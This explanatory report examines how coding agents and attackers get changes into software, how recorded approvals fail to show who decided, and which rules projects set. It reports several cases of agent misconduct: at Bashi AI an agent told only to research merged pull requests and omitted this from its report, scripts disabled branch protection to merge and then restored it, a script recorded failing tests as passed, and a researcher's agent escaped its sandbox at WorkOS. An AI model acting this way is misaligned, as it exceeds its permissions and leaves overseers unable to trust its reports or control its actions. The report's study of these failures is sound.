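An attacker who steals the right credential may not need to send pull requests, as Doist's attacker did. In March 2026 someone took over the GitHub account of an employee at Apify, which provides tools for collecting data from websites. According to Apify's *Security Incident Notification* (2026), the attacker wrote malicious code directly into several branches of the company's repositories. Apify linked the theft to a wider malware campaign and found no sign that customer data was affected.

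Someone with a stolen publishing token can release code without going through the company's repository. On 17 February 2026, an attacker used such a token to publish an unauthorised version of the command-line tool for Cline, an open-source coding agent. According to Cline's security advisory, the tool's own code was unchanged, but the attacker had added an instruction that installed OpenClaw, the free agent software, on users' computers. The version stayed available for about eight hours. Branch protection on Cline's repository could not have stopped it, because the change never passed through the repository. The missing control was at the release step, where the token alone was enough to publish under Cline's name. It is not known whether an agent wrote the added instruction.

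### Access that nobody took away

Volunteers have contributed for many years to Plone, an open-source system for managing websites. Some had long since stopped but could still change its code. Plone's release manager disclosed this on a security mailing list on 31 January 2026, after someone had misused the access. Van Rees (2026) writes in *Security incident on plone GitHub org with force pushes* that the project had been planning to remove old permissions "without stepping on too many toes".

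On 7 January someone used a former contributor's account to put malicious code into branches of five Plone repositories. The team does not suspect the contributor, who helped with the investigation. He said, based on what GitHub's support staff had told him, that an attacker had created an access token in his name and waited two months before using it.

Plone's developers found most of the code quickly, because GitHub had automatically noted on some open pull requests that someone had overwritten their branches. They missed one change to the main branch of the plone.app.mosaic repository. It looked like a routine version number update and was dated December, several weeks before the attack. Its malicious code targeted developers who build the software, and would have stolen credentials from their machines. Van Rees removed it and does not report that any release contained it.

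Most of Plone's repositories already had a setting that stops anyone from overwriting the main branch, but this one evidently did not. The earlier failure was that the project did not remove the former contributor's permissions when he stopped contributing. The attacker's token gave only the access his account had, so without those permissions it could not have been used to change Plone's code. Van Rees does not mention an agent, and an attacker would not have needed one.

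Left-over access can cause trouble even when nobody steals it. Suppose Pennywell once gave Ines write access to help test a new version, then forgot about it. She asks her agent to get the spreadsheet fix into the app. The agent finds her GitHub login on her computer, discovers that it allows changes to the main branch, and puts the fix there. Ines hasn't broken into anything and the fix is good, but Pennywell never agreed to it. GitHub would record it as an ordinary change by an authorised user.

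Borrowed logins confuse the record further. If one of Pennywell's founders lends a login to an investor, and the investor's agent changes the app, GitHub will list the founder as the author. Anyone who later checks who approved the change will find the founder's name, even though the founder may not have known about it.

These examples are hypothetical. None of the incidents at Amazon, Datadog, Trivy, Doist, Apify, Cline or Plone involved a well-meaning former employee, customer or investor who used borrowed or leftover access to ship agent-written code. The hacker at Amazon claimed to be giving a warning, but had no previously granted access. Such cases may be hard to find, because a company that receives a useful fix by an improper route has little reason to publicise it.

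Two real incidents come close to a code change that nobody at the company accepted. When kody-w's agent used his login to send Gas Town a dark theme, the maintainers could have refused it, because he had no reported write access. With write access, the agent could have changed the code directly. In October 2026, a security researcher's AI agent escaped its testing environment and reached an internal tool at WorkOS, a company that provides login systems for other businesses. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* describes this as unauthorised access to the tool, which is different from a change to the product's code.

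### The cases compared

Only hackerbot-claw's changes are attributed to an agent, and that attribution is based largely on the account's own profile. In the table, "merged" means someone accepted a proposed change into the product's code, so it excludes code that an attacker wrote directly into a repository.

| Case | Did an agent write it? | Merged? | Released to users? | Which approval was missing? |
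|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Not known | No, written directly into the repository | Yes, but it failed to run | Nobody accepted it |
| Plone, January 2026 | Not known | No, written directly into one main branch | No release reported | Nobody accepted it |
| Cline, February 2026 | Not known | No, published without entering the repository | Yes | Nobody accepted it |
| Datadog (hackerbot-claw), February 2026 | Yes, by the account's own description | No, confined to a separate branch | No | Nobody accepted it |
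| Trivy (hackerbot-claw), February 2026 | Yes, by the account's own description | No, written directly into the repository | The account pushed a suspicious extension; its reach is not reported | Nobody accepted it |
| Apify, March 2026 | Not known | No, written directly into several branches | Not reported | Nobody accepted it |
| Todoist, November 2026 | Not known | Not reported | No, but the attacker took users' data | Not known: no acceptance, no human decision, or acceptance on false information |

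## What does a recorded approval prove when agents can approve?

Doist has not said whether a person approved the attacker's changes to its build pipeline. Its staff can look up which accounts approved them, but may still not know whether a person did. A coding agent can approve a pull request through its operator's account, and GitHub then records the approval as the operator's.

### What GitHub stores

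When Tomas approves Ines's fix, GitHub stores a review. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, the review contains the account that submitted it, that account's relationship to the repository, a state such as "approved", the time, an identifier for the exact version of the code, and any comment Tomas wrote. He must write a comment if he asks for changes, but not if he approves.

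The review has no field for who made the decision. It doesn't record whether Tomas opened the file or how much of it he read. A program can also submit an approval, using a token that has permission to write to pull requests. If Tomas's agent approves with such a token for his account, GitHub stores the same information as if he had clicked the button himself.

Farrag and Saber point out that approvals never showed what the approver had understood. Simple programs have also approved or merged routine updates for years, but they follow rules, such as accepting any minor update that passes its tests, and don't judge the code. An agent can assess a particular change and then submit an approval that looks like a person's.

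### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) measured how often this happened at his own company, Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads confidential financial documents and helps lenders assess borrowers. Manji is the technical lead and works with two engineers. The company was preparing for SOC 2, an independent audit of how it protects customers' data, and wanted its repository to show who had approved each change.

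Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code at once, each with its own written instructions. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another merged code. None of the agents had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used his login, which had permission to approve and merge pull requests and to change the branch protection rules. The engineers' sessions used the engineers' logins.

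The study covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji associates 657 of them (84%) with agents. Of these, 229 carried a marker, such as a line naming an agent as co-author. The other 428 came from his account without a marker, and he counted them because his sessions opened nearly all of his pull requests. He could check 342 of the 428 against saved transcripts, which showed that a session had opened 330 of them. These counts do not measure how much of the code the agents wrote.

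From 3 October, Bashi's branch protection consistently blocked merges into the main branch unless an account other than the author's had approved the change and the required tests had passed. By 16 October, the company had made 263 merges into that branch, excluding automatic updates of outside components, and all of them had the required approval.

| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
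|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| Manji's only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's, with an agent marker | 57 |
| Manji's only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's, without a marker | 14 |

In 71 merges (27%), the only valid approval was therefore one an agent had submitted through Manji's account. By the end of the study, 43 of these changes had reached the live product.

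Manji also looked at a slightly longer period, starting on 28 September, when the team began working under the approval rule. His account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests in that time, and an agent submitted every approval. He established this by matching commands in the transcripts to events on GitHub. He checked 15 of the matches by hand, and all were correct.

### Who made the decision?

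A person may have decided on some of these 71 changes. Manji says he made some of the decisions himself and had an agent pass them on. He left others to agents he had told to review the code critically. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now establish who decided on any of the 71.

Who accepted a change affects whether the owner approved it. If Manji read the change, accepted it and told an agent to submit his approval, the agent only passed on his decision. If the agent reviewed and accepted the change, Manji's own decision came earlier, when he let the agent do this.

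That earlier decision might be enough, because Manji was responsible for accepting changes or delegating that job, and he describes the arrangement as the intended workflow. But Bashi offered its approvals as evidence that a second person had examined each change. In 57 merges, an agent had worked on the code and another agent session had submitted the approval, but GitHub's record showed one person checking another's work.

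The 192 merges approved from engineers' accounts are not a reliable comparison group. One of the two engineers told Manji that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, and that the engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so he could not check whether agents had submitted any of those approvals.

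An agent's account can also have permission to do something the agent has been told not to do. On 19 August, one of Bashi's agents was told to do research, report back and take no action, but it merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The agent left this out of its report, and the team found out through a routine query. GitHub allowed the merges because the account had permission to make them. Manji does not say whether the two changes reached users.

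Even when a person makes the decision, the record of it can be wrong. On 16 October, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that somebody first corrected a figure that could be mistaken for a valid one. GitHub has no state for a conditional approval, so it recorded two ordinary ones. Both changes were then merged into the product through Manji's account without the correction.

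### Checking a merge against its record

The record can still prove that the approval and the tests came before the merge and applied to the code that was merged. GitHub enforces this on a protected branch if the owner has chosen the right settings. Manji wrote a separate check that works from the stored records, so it also finds problems with merges made while the protection was off.

The check goes through the following steps for each merged pull request:

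1. Identify the final version of the code in the pull request.
2. Look for an approval of that exact version, submitted before the merge by an account other than the author's. It must be that reviewer's latest verdict, and it must still be valid.
3. Find the latest required test run on that version that started before the merge. It must have finished successfully before the merge.

The merge passes only if it meets the conditions in both the second and third steps. The exact version matters because an agent can add code after a reviewer has approved. If Tomas approves Ines's one-line fix and her agent then adds a second line, his approval doesn't cover that line.

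In one of the 57 merges described above, an engineer's account opens a pull request containing an agent's work. Manji's agent reviews it and approves the final version through his account. The tests pass on that version, and the merge follows. This merge would pass the check because the approving account differs from the author's, the steps happened in the right order, and the approval and tests both apply to the final version.

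A merge failed on 14 October. Agents had built a redesign of the product's interface as a stack of eight pull requests, in which the lowest started from the main branch and every other one built on the pull request beneath. Between 17:05 and 17:15, an engineer approved the whole stack. At 17:16:43 an agent ran a single command to merge the upper seven from the top down, which took about a minute.

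The agent merged number 1345 into the branch of number 1344, which gave number 1344 a new final version. Nine seconds later it merged number 1344. The engineer had approved the previous version, and the tests on the new version began more than ten minutes after the merge.

| Condition | One of the 57 merges | Pull request 1344 |
|---|---|---|
| Another account approved before the merge | Yes, through an agent | Yes, an engineer's |
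| The approval names the merged version | Yes | No |
| The tests passed on that version before the merge | Yes | No |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The merge that failed is probably the less worrying of the two. Bashi's rule did not cover merges between working branches, and the tests on number 1344 later passed. The combined redesign, which changed 1,325 lines in 56 files, still had to go through pull request 1337 to reach the main branch. GitHub cancelled the engineer's earlier approval of 1337 because its contents had changed. The engineer approved the new version at 17:51:59, the tests passed at 18:06:30, and the merge followed 14 seconds later. Manji doesn't report whether the redesign reached users.

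Number 1337 therefore passes the check, but a pass proves only the order of events and the version involved. The record does not show how closely the engineer examined the combined redesign, just as it does not show whether Manji looked at any of the 57 changes.

### When the rule was switched off

The check is more informative about the weeks when Bashi's protection was incomplete. Up to 27 September, 103 of 391 merges passed, mainly because administrators could merge without an approval and usually did. Between 28 September and 2 October, 41 of 59 passed.

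Agents caused some of the failures in that second period by suspending the rule. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, during emergency work on a security problem, scripts repeatedly removed the restriction on administrators, merged a change and put the restriction back. Of the 18 merges that failed the check in this period, 14 received an approval afterwards and four never did.

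On 1 October the merge script also misreported test results. It read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the result of the required test, and recorded the test as passed for four merges. The test had failed for three of them and had not started when the fourth was merged.

Agents could do all this because they used Manji's administrator login, which let them both submit an approval and remove the requirement for one. An owner who looks only at today's settings would see that the rule is on and could miss the ten seconds when it was off. Bashi's GitHub plan did not give Manji access to the log of past settings through GitHub's programming interface, so he reconstructed the changes from transcripts and the team's notes. Agents had helped write those notes, which included the false test results.

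### What the study can support

Bashi is one startup with three engineers and one repository, and the period of consistent enforcement lasted two weeks. The 27% figure depends heavily on how Manji organised his agents, so it is not a sound estimate for other companies. His survey of reviewers had two respondents, both of whom he manages.

Manji also directed the agents he was studying and chose which incidents to record. Claude helped him analyse the data and draft the paper. The product's code and the transcripts are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the full analysis, although he plans to release his scripts and summary tables. But the main finding does not make him look good. He could have said that he made all 71 decisions himself, and nobody could have disproved it from the records.

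Everyone in the study was an insider, and the agents were working for the company. No outsider used Manji's account, but GitHub's record of an approval would have looked the same if one had.

Suppose Tomas lets his own agent approve small changes to Pennywell's app through his account. A week later, somebody steals his token and uses another agent to approve a change. Both reviews show Tomas's name, the approved version and the time. Pennywell can't tell from these details alone which approval came from Tomas's agent. The theft is also harder to notice because Tomas lets an agent approve code, so his colleagues are used to seeing approvals under his name when he is away from his desk.

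Manji could identify the agents' actions because they ran on his computer, where Claude Code keeps transcripts for about 30 days. Pennywell would not have the thief's transcripts. It might still detect the theft from other evidence, such as an unfamiliar sign-in, but not from the approval.

The risk is much smaller when an outsider's agent uses the outsider's own account, because a review from someone without write access doesn't count towards the required approvals.

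### How vendors identify their agents

A company could avoid some of this confusion if the record showed when an agent was acting. Farrag and Saber compared what the vendors of four coding agents had published about this by 16 August 2026. They studied the documentation but did not test the products, so an agent may not behave as documented.

| Agent | How it marks commits | Limits on approvals and merges |
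|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | The agent is the author, and the person who set the task is co-author | It cannot approve or merge its own pull requests |
| Devin | Its chat agent's commits appear under the Devin bot | The documentation recommends human review, but users can turn on automatic merging |
| Cursor | A badge shows that the commit came from Cursor, but not whether a person or the agent wrote it | A separate feature can approve changes up to a chosen risk level |
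| Claude Code | A line names the model as co-author, unless the user turns this off | In auto mode, it blocks approval of its own pull requests and merges that no human has approved |

When a person writes a comment in Devin's review tool, it appears under that person's GitHub account. Claude Code can also post its own replies under its user's account, and only a label in the text identifies them as the agent's. A maintainer may therefore see two comments from the same account, one written by a person and the other by an agent.

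### Limits on approving an agent's own work

According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person who asks the Copilot agent for a change also cannot supply one of the approvals the repository requires, so somebody else must approve it. Without this limit, Tomas could have Copilot write a change and then approve it alone, although Pennywell's rule was meant to involve two people. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes the same restriction and presents the co-author credit as a way to keep responsibility clear.

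The restriction works only if the repository requires approvals and GitHub can identify who set the task. At Bashi, agents worked through people's accounts, so GitHub had only the account names. It could require two different accounts, but could not detect that agents were using both.

Copilot's limits also cover less than they first appear to. Farrag and Saber found that a session in GitHub's Copilot app can merge a pull request that meets the repository's conditions if a user tells it to. Since September, administrators have also been able to let Copilot's separate code reviewer give approvals that count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default. The announcement does not address whether the reviewer may approve code that Copilot's own coding agent wrote.

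GitHub can record more about an agent that has its own identity. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes entries that mark the actor as an agent and name the person who started the action. Some also identify the agent's session. If the agents at Bashi had used separate identities and GitHub had logged their reviews this way, the entries would have shown which approvals came from agents, but not whether Manji had made the decision himself.

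Only owners of enterprise accounts can see this log, which covers the last 180 days. Farrag and Saber found that its entry for a submitted review does not distinguish an approval from a comment. They conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could say who had endorsed it. This seems too strong, because the pull request has a separate record of reviews, with the account and state of each, and GitHub does not allow anyone to delete a submitted review. An investigator could therefore still find the approving account, but might have lost the evidence that an agent was using it.

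Even when everybody knows that Cursor's agent is approving code, the person who configured it may not have had the authority to do so. According to Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval*, every team member can create or edit the approval feature on the Team plan, while only team administrators can edit it on the Enterprise plan. At a company on the Team plan, somebody with no authority over what enters the product might therefore be able to raise the level of risk that the agent may accept. The agent would then be correctly following settings that the company had not chosen.

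The identity behind these approvals can also be unclear. Farrag and Saber report that Cursor's automations run with the login of the person who set them up until the team moves them to a shared account. The documentation they examined does not specify which identity appears on the approval. If it is the person's, a team could unintentionally create the same kind of record as Bashi.

Claude Code's limits depend on the mode the user chooses. In auto mode, a second AI model checks actions before the agent takes them. When Farrag and Saber collected their documents, sessions on the Enterprise plan did not start in this mode. Anthropic has since made it the default on every plan for Claude Code in a terminal or in Visual Studio Code. Anthropic warns that the mode doesn't guarantee safety. Users can lift some of the blocks by naming the exact action they want to allow, and can approve a blocked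 action so the agent can retry it.

Auto mode also blocks pull requests to another organisation's repository unless the user has named that repository. This addresses what kody-w says happened in January, when his agent sent code to Gas Town without being asked. The block lets the sender decide whether to contribute and keeps the project from receiving code that nobody chose to send.

The rule against merging a pull request that no human has approved is harder to apply, because it requires evidence that a human approved it. GitHub listed an approval from Manji's account for each of the 71 merges at Bashi. An agent that relied on this record would have concluded that a human had approved them all.

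## Can human and automated reviewers still catch a change that should not be merged?

Manji could not determine which of the 71 approvals under his name were his own decisions. Maintainers can avoid this by reading every change themselves, but many projects now receive more changes than their maintainers have time to read.

### More pull requests than people can read

Apache DataFusion, open-source software for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, adds that the number of accounts sending their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

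Lamb, who reviews code for the project, thinks most new pull requests came from short prompts to coding agents and that their senders had barely checked the results. He thinks so partly because some accounts had sent more than 500. He also thinks most of the senders mean well.

Suppose a maintainer needs 30 minutes to understand the problem behind a pull request, read the code, check the tests and reply. The 12 pull requests would then take six hours to review, at least twice as long as the account took to open them. They would take 36 minutes at the three minutes each allowed by Yegge's schedule for Gas Town. Reviewing all 500 open pull requests at half an hour each would take one person 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, not counting replies to comments.

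Careful reading improves the code. In one case, Lamb asked for changes to a pull request of more than 1,200 lines, and the version DataFusion merged had 191. In another, several contributors each sent a patch to support one more kind of query. Each patch introduced bugs that gave wrong results, so the maintainers stopped accepting them and began designing a general solution. A reviewer who saw only one of those patches might have found nothing wrong with the idea.

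Lamb also reports that maintainers increasingly seem to approve pull requests solely because a coding agent has approved them, and that this is making the code worse. He has started rechecking approved pull requests before they are merged.

### What reviewers say they require

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, asking each person matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Of the respondents, 78% had reviewed at least 10 AI-written pull requests, and 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones.

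| Respondents' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| They approve mainly once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| They approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They block a change if they cannot verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| They approve it anyway and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| They stop reviewing if it is unclear who is responsible for the code | 14.6% | 29.3% |

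Respondents still used tests to check AI-written code, but fewer accepted passing tests as enough to approve it. An agent that has misunderstood a task can write a test containing the same misunderstanding, and the test will pass. Some also said they had nobody to ask why a change was made, because the person who sent it did not understand it.

In the same survey, the most common reason for postponing or skipping a review, chosen by 65% of respondents, was a vague or generic AI-written description (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*). About half would put off a very large change that the sender had not split up, and about half would put off a change that altered the product's behaviour without adding tests.

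Passing the tests reassured respondents less when AI had written the code. The difference was largest for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. If the tests passed, 52% would probably accept a person's refactoring without further explanation, but only 20% would accept an AI's. For code that affects security, the figures were 8% for a person's code and 5% for an AI's.

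When a newcomer sends AI-written code, respondents look mainly at how that person behaves during the review. A professional response to feedback was highly influential for 82%, and an active GitHub profile for only 23%. The profile that Kai Gritun built in two weeks would therefore have impressed few of them, but the agent behind it also answered maintainers' technical comments and revised its code, which is the behaviour respondents said they valued most. A person using an agent can send good replies without understanding them, so Rahman and colleagues' argument that it is hard to respond well without understanding the change may hold only for people working alone.

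These answers are self-reported, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may misremember their habits or make themselves sound more careful than they are. On the questions about accepting code that passes its tests, the AI version always came second and mentioned human explanation, which may have exaggerated the difference. The researchers had 3,873 public email addresses to recruit from and also advertised on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses. People with strong feelings about AI-written code may have been more likely to reply.

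In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues discuss, 385 developers accepted or rejected changes labelled as written by a person or by AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. Reviewers may distrust AI-written code and still approve a faulty change that is hard to follow. The survey did not test whether its respondents could find faults, so it is not evidence that their stricter standards work.

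### How Meta approves changes automatically

Some companies have responded to the extra code by letting software approve part of it. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and AI agents accounted for over 80% of the increase. The average change also roughly doubled in size, and reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours.

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the company's system, called RADAR. Meta also has a tool that gives an AI agent standard coding tasks, such as removing unused code. A change from that tool goes through these steps:

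1. RADAR checks the record of that type of task. Over the past 60 days, its changes must have caused no incidents in live products, and people must have reversed or rejected few of them.
2. Fixed rules send some code to a person however safe it looks. This includes open-source code and code subject to US financial reporting controls.
3. A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident and ranks it against other changes. It must fall within the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if Meta has put that type of task on a list with strong safety records.
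4. An AI reviewer reads the code and looks for signs of risk, such as a logic error or a security weakness. It must find none, and its confidence that the change is safe must be at least 8 out of 10.
5. If the change passes every step, RADAR merges it after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. If the change fails any step, it goes to a human reviewer.

The limit is stricter for changes written by people, which by default must be among the safest 5%. The author must also have a suitable job or have made more than 10 changes in the past year, and must be on a team rota for urgent faults. If the change passes, the author can merge it immediately and a colleague reads it later. Further checks can remove the need for anyone else to read it.

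By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Meta reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at one-third the rate of other changes, and they caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate.

These figures show that Meta can run RADAR at a large scale without obvious harm, but not that it reviews code better than people do, because it selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble. Those changes would probably have caused fewer incidents than other changes under human review too. A fairer test would randomly assign half of the changes that qualify for RADAR to human reviewers. Adams and colleagues, who work at Meta, say that their comparisons do not establish cause and effect.

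The paper's reported time savings are also hard to interpret. It reports that the median time spent on review was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes, and that the median time to finish a change was "over 330%" lower. The second figure is impossible, because a duration can't fall by more than 100%. It may mean that human-reviewed changes took more than four times as long to finish.

Meta trained the risk model mainly to predict incidents in live products. Code that secretly copies customers' data to a stranger might not cause a noticeable fault, so it could receive a low risk score. The AI reviewer might still flag the code as dangerous, but the paper reports no test with deliberately harmful changes.

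### Whose pull requests qualify

RADAR decides who may use automatic approval before it examines the code. Other systems leave more of that decision to the owner.

PyTorch, an open-source library for building AI models, has its own version of RADAR called GreenLight. It lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). A May plan for the tool (PyTorch, 2026) limited it to maintainers who could already approve changes to the affected files, because the method depends on trusting the author. The aim was to save time on changes that were already easy to review, without lowering the standard for merging them.

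A person must therefore still review an outsider's change to PyTorch. *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (ezyang, 2026) points out that this differs from reviewing a colleague's work. Colleagues can build a shared understanding over many reviews, but a maintainer may not want a long relationship with someone who has sent one patch.

Once a maintainer has approved an outsider's pull request, a PyTorch tool can monitor the test results and start Claude when something needs fixing, until the change can be merged. According to PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026), the AI works only on code that a person has read, and the original author stays out of the process for security reasons. However, the tool's own changes also count as trusted, so the merged version may contain AI-written lines that the approving maintainer never saw.

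Anthropic launched a test version of Claude Ship in November 2026 in response to the growing queue of unreviewed pull requests that Smith (2026) describes in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*. One part of the product reviews code, another fixes problems, and a third, called Approvals, determines who must approve a change. The owner writes a policy file stating how many people must approve changes to each part of the repository and where Claude may approve them.

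Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains that Approvals reads the policy from the repository's default branch, usually the main one, and follows the strictest rule that applies to the pull request. A sender should therefore not be able to escape a rule by rewriting the policy in the same pull request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, owners can begin with a mode in which Claude reports what it would have decided but approves nothing. They can then compare its decisions with their own reviewers'.

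GitHub's Copilot reviewer uses simpler rules. Administrators can allow its approvals to count and choose which files it may approve. If someone adds code after Copilot has approved a pull request, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a person's. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to very large pull requests and to those opened by bots, including its own coding agent.

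| System | Whose changes can it approve? | Does it exclude outsiders? | What does the vendor warn of? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | Those of eligible authors and approved automated tasks at Meta | In effect, yes, since it never approves open-source code | The safety comparisons do not show cause and effect |
| GreenLight | Those of PyTorch's maintainers | Yes | The method depends on trusting the author |
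| Claude Ship | Those that the owner's policy allows | The product page mentions no such limit | It may miss bugs and security weaknesses |
| Copilot | Those in files that administrators choose | The announcement mentions no such limit | The announcement gives no warning about missed faults |

*Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026) reports a warning about the quality of Claude Ship's review. Even when the review is correct, an owner could also have a problem if the policy lets Claude approve a change from someone who was not supposed to make it.

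Under Meta's rules, a person would review Ines's one-line fix to Pennywell's app because the app's code is public. A person would also review it under PyTorch's rules, but because Ines is not a maintainer. If Pennywell used Copilot and had allowed it to approve changes to the export files, Copilot's approval might be the only one the repository required. Someone with write access would still have to merge the fix, or have set up a program to do so.

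The translator who has write access to correct the French menus is a harder case. PyTorch's plan would stop her from getting automatic approval for a change to the banking code, because she has no right to approve changes to those files. Copilot's file settings would stop her only if an administrator had kept the banking files off the list. Keeping them off would also send routine banking changes by Pennywell's own engineers to a human reviewer, because the announced settings apply to files regardless of who wrote the change.

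### AI reviewers on AI-written code

An AI may now be reviewing code that another AI wrote. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) looked for such cases in public GitHub activity between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. They identified agents by the standard text that some add to their work, or by vendor-controlled accounts.

One study found 2,830,284 pull requests written by agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had received at least one review from an AI. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 of these cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both figures include the 4,773 pull requests that received both kinds of review.

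The researchers found that the practice grew from fewer than 100 cases in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third. The median wait for a first AI review was 4.7 minutes when the same product had written the code and 1.2 minutes when a different product had. The researchers warn against reading much into this difference, because the two groups involved different reviewers and many records lacked usable times. In both groups, the AI review usually arrived well before a maintainer was likely to have read the code.

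Some AI products review their own code far more often than others. Copilot reviewed nearly 96% of its own pull requests that received an AI review. Other AI products reviewed almost all of the AI-reviewed pull requests from Claude Code and Cursor.

If the same system writes and reviews a change, it might miss its own mistakes. The study can't show whether this happens, because it did not check whether the reviews were correct. Using separate products does not guarantee an independent review, since they may use the same underlying model.

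In the study, CodeRabbit, a product that only reviews code, suggested restructuring in 35% of its classified comments on Claude Code's pull requests and 10.5% of those on Copilot's. The agents may have written different kinds of code, so the gap does not show that CodeRabbit treats them differently.

The 8.8% figure is uncertain. The researchers discarded 38% of the pull requests they initially suspected an agent had written, mostly because a branch name was the only evidence. They may also have missed AI reviews that left no recognisable mark. They did not look for human reviews, so a person may also have reviewed any of these pull requests. An AI review often consists only of comments rather than an approval, and the study does not report how many pull requests entered a product on an AI's approval alone.

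### Safe code and authorised code

The strongest argument for automatic approval is that people have too little time to review everything properly. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, by the web hosting company Vercel, describes an agent that approves and merges that share of pull requests on its own. The repository receives more than 400 pull requests a week, so the agent merges over 230. Even at ten minutes each, reading those would take a person most of a working week. The average time to merge a pull request fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours.

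If reviewers spend the time they save on changes that could do serious damage, review may improve overall. An AI reviewer can also apply the same checklist to every change. PyTorch wants to use AI to check, for example, whether a change adds a feature that outside programmers will come to rely on, which a human reviewer might forget to check late in the day. The human review that automation replaces may not have been careful either. Lamb found that maintainers approved changes on an agent's word.

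But a code review can establish only whether a change seems safe and correct, not whether the sender had any right to make it. Tomas might look at a good fix to the banking code and ask why the translator sent it. An AI reviewer with access only to the code could not ask that question, and one with more information might not be instructed to.

Meta and PyTorch partly answer this objection by restricting automatic approval to people they trust, but their systems still have to identify those people by their accounts. A list of trusted authors would have kept out Ines but not the attacker at Doist, who used a trusted developer's account. The AI reviewer there treated the attacker's changes to Todoist's build pipeline as normal.

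Code review then matters more because it may be the only check left. An AI reviewer without instructions to look for data theft may miss it, as Doist's did.

Human reviewers have an advantage over automated ones if they know the supposed author. They can notice, for example, that a colleague on holiday has changed the build pipeline, and call to ask about it. They are less likely to do so if they have another 40 pull requests to read that day.

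An owner can consent to automatic approvals in advance, but its settings may allow more than it intended. Suppose Pennywell wants to let its own engineers update the help pages after an AI review. If its settings limit only which files the AI reviewer may approve, the reviewer could also approve an outsider's change to those pages.

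## What rules do projects set for agent-written contributions, and do agents follow them?

Pennywell's settings control which changes GitHub will accept, but Ines can't see most of those settings. If Pennywell wants her to know beforehand whether it takes agent-written code, it has to write a rule. Owners usually put such rules in a contribution guide, a file in the repository that explains how to send changes, or in a separate AI policy. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) tracked 92 of these separate AI policy files. Projects had created 8 of them in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and had already revised about half of the 92.

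### Five kinds of rule

Some owners ban AI-written code. The developers of Aseprite, a commercial program for drawing pixel art, write that they are "not going to merge code generated by AI or co-authored by AI" (Hora and Robbes, 2026, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*). Such a ban may still allow private use of AI. OpenJDK, which develops the open-source version of Java, lets contributors use AI privately to understand, debug and review its code, but they may not submit what the AI generates (Robles and German).

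A narrower rule excludes only agents that act alone. Astral accepts AI-assisted changes to uv, its tool for installing Python packages, if a person understands the work, but it does not allow autonomous agents. Zed Industries also doesn't accept contributions from autonomous agents to its code editor. Ines doesn't understand her fix, so she couldn't send it under Astral's rule.

Other owners allow AI-written code if the contributor discloses it. Deno, a company that makes software for running JavaScript, requires contributors to disclose AI use in the pull request's description. It promises not to penalise them for using AI, but rejects pull requests if it suspects undisclosed use.

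Under Oracle's rule for Graal, its software for running programs in Java and other languages, the person who submits a change remains responsible for all of it, including any part that AI helped to write. The maintainers of CloudNativePG, which manages databases, apply the same principle in reviews and never allow a contributor to answer a question by saying that the AI generated the code.

ClickHouse, a database company, doesn't distinguish between agent-written and human-written contributions. Contributors don't have to disclose AI use, because the company considers AI a normal tool, like a keyboard.

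Many owners combine several of these rules, and some apply them only to outsiders. Robles and German found five projects, including the data-processing library Polars, that let trusted maintainers use AI at their own discretion but hold everyone else to strict rules. The company behind the drawing tool tldraw closed all pull requests from outsiders, whether a person or an AI wrote them, until GitHub offers better ways to manage contributions.

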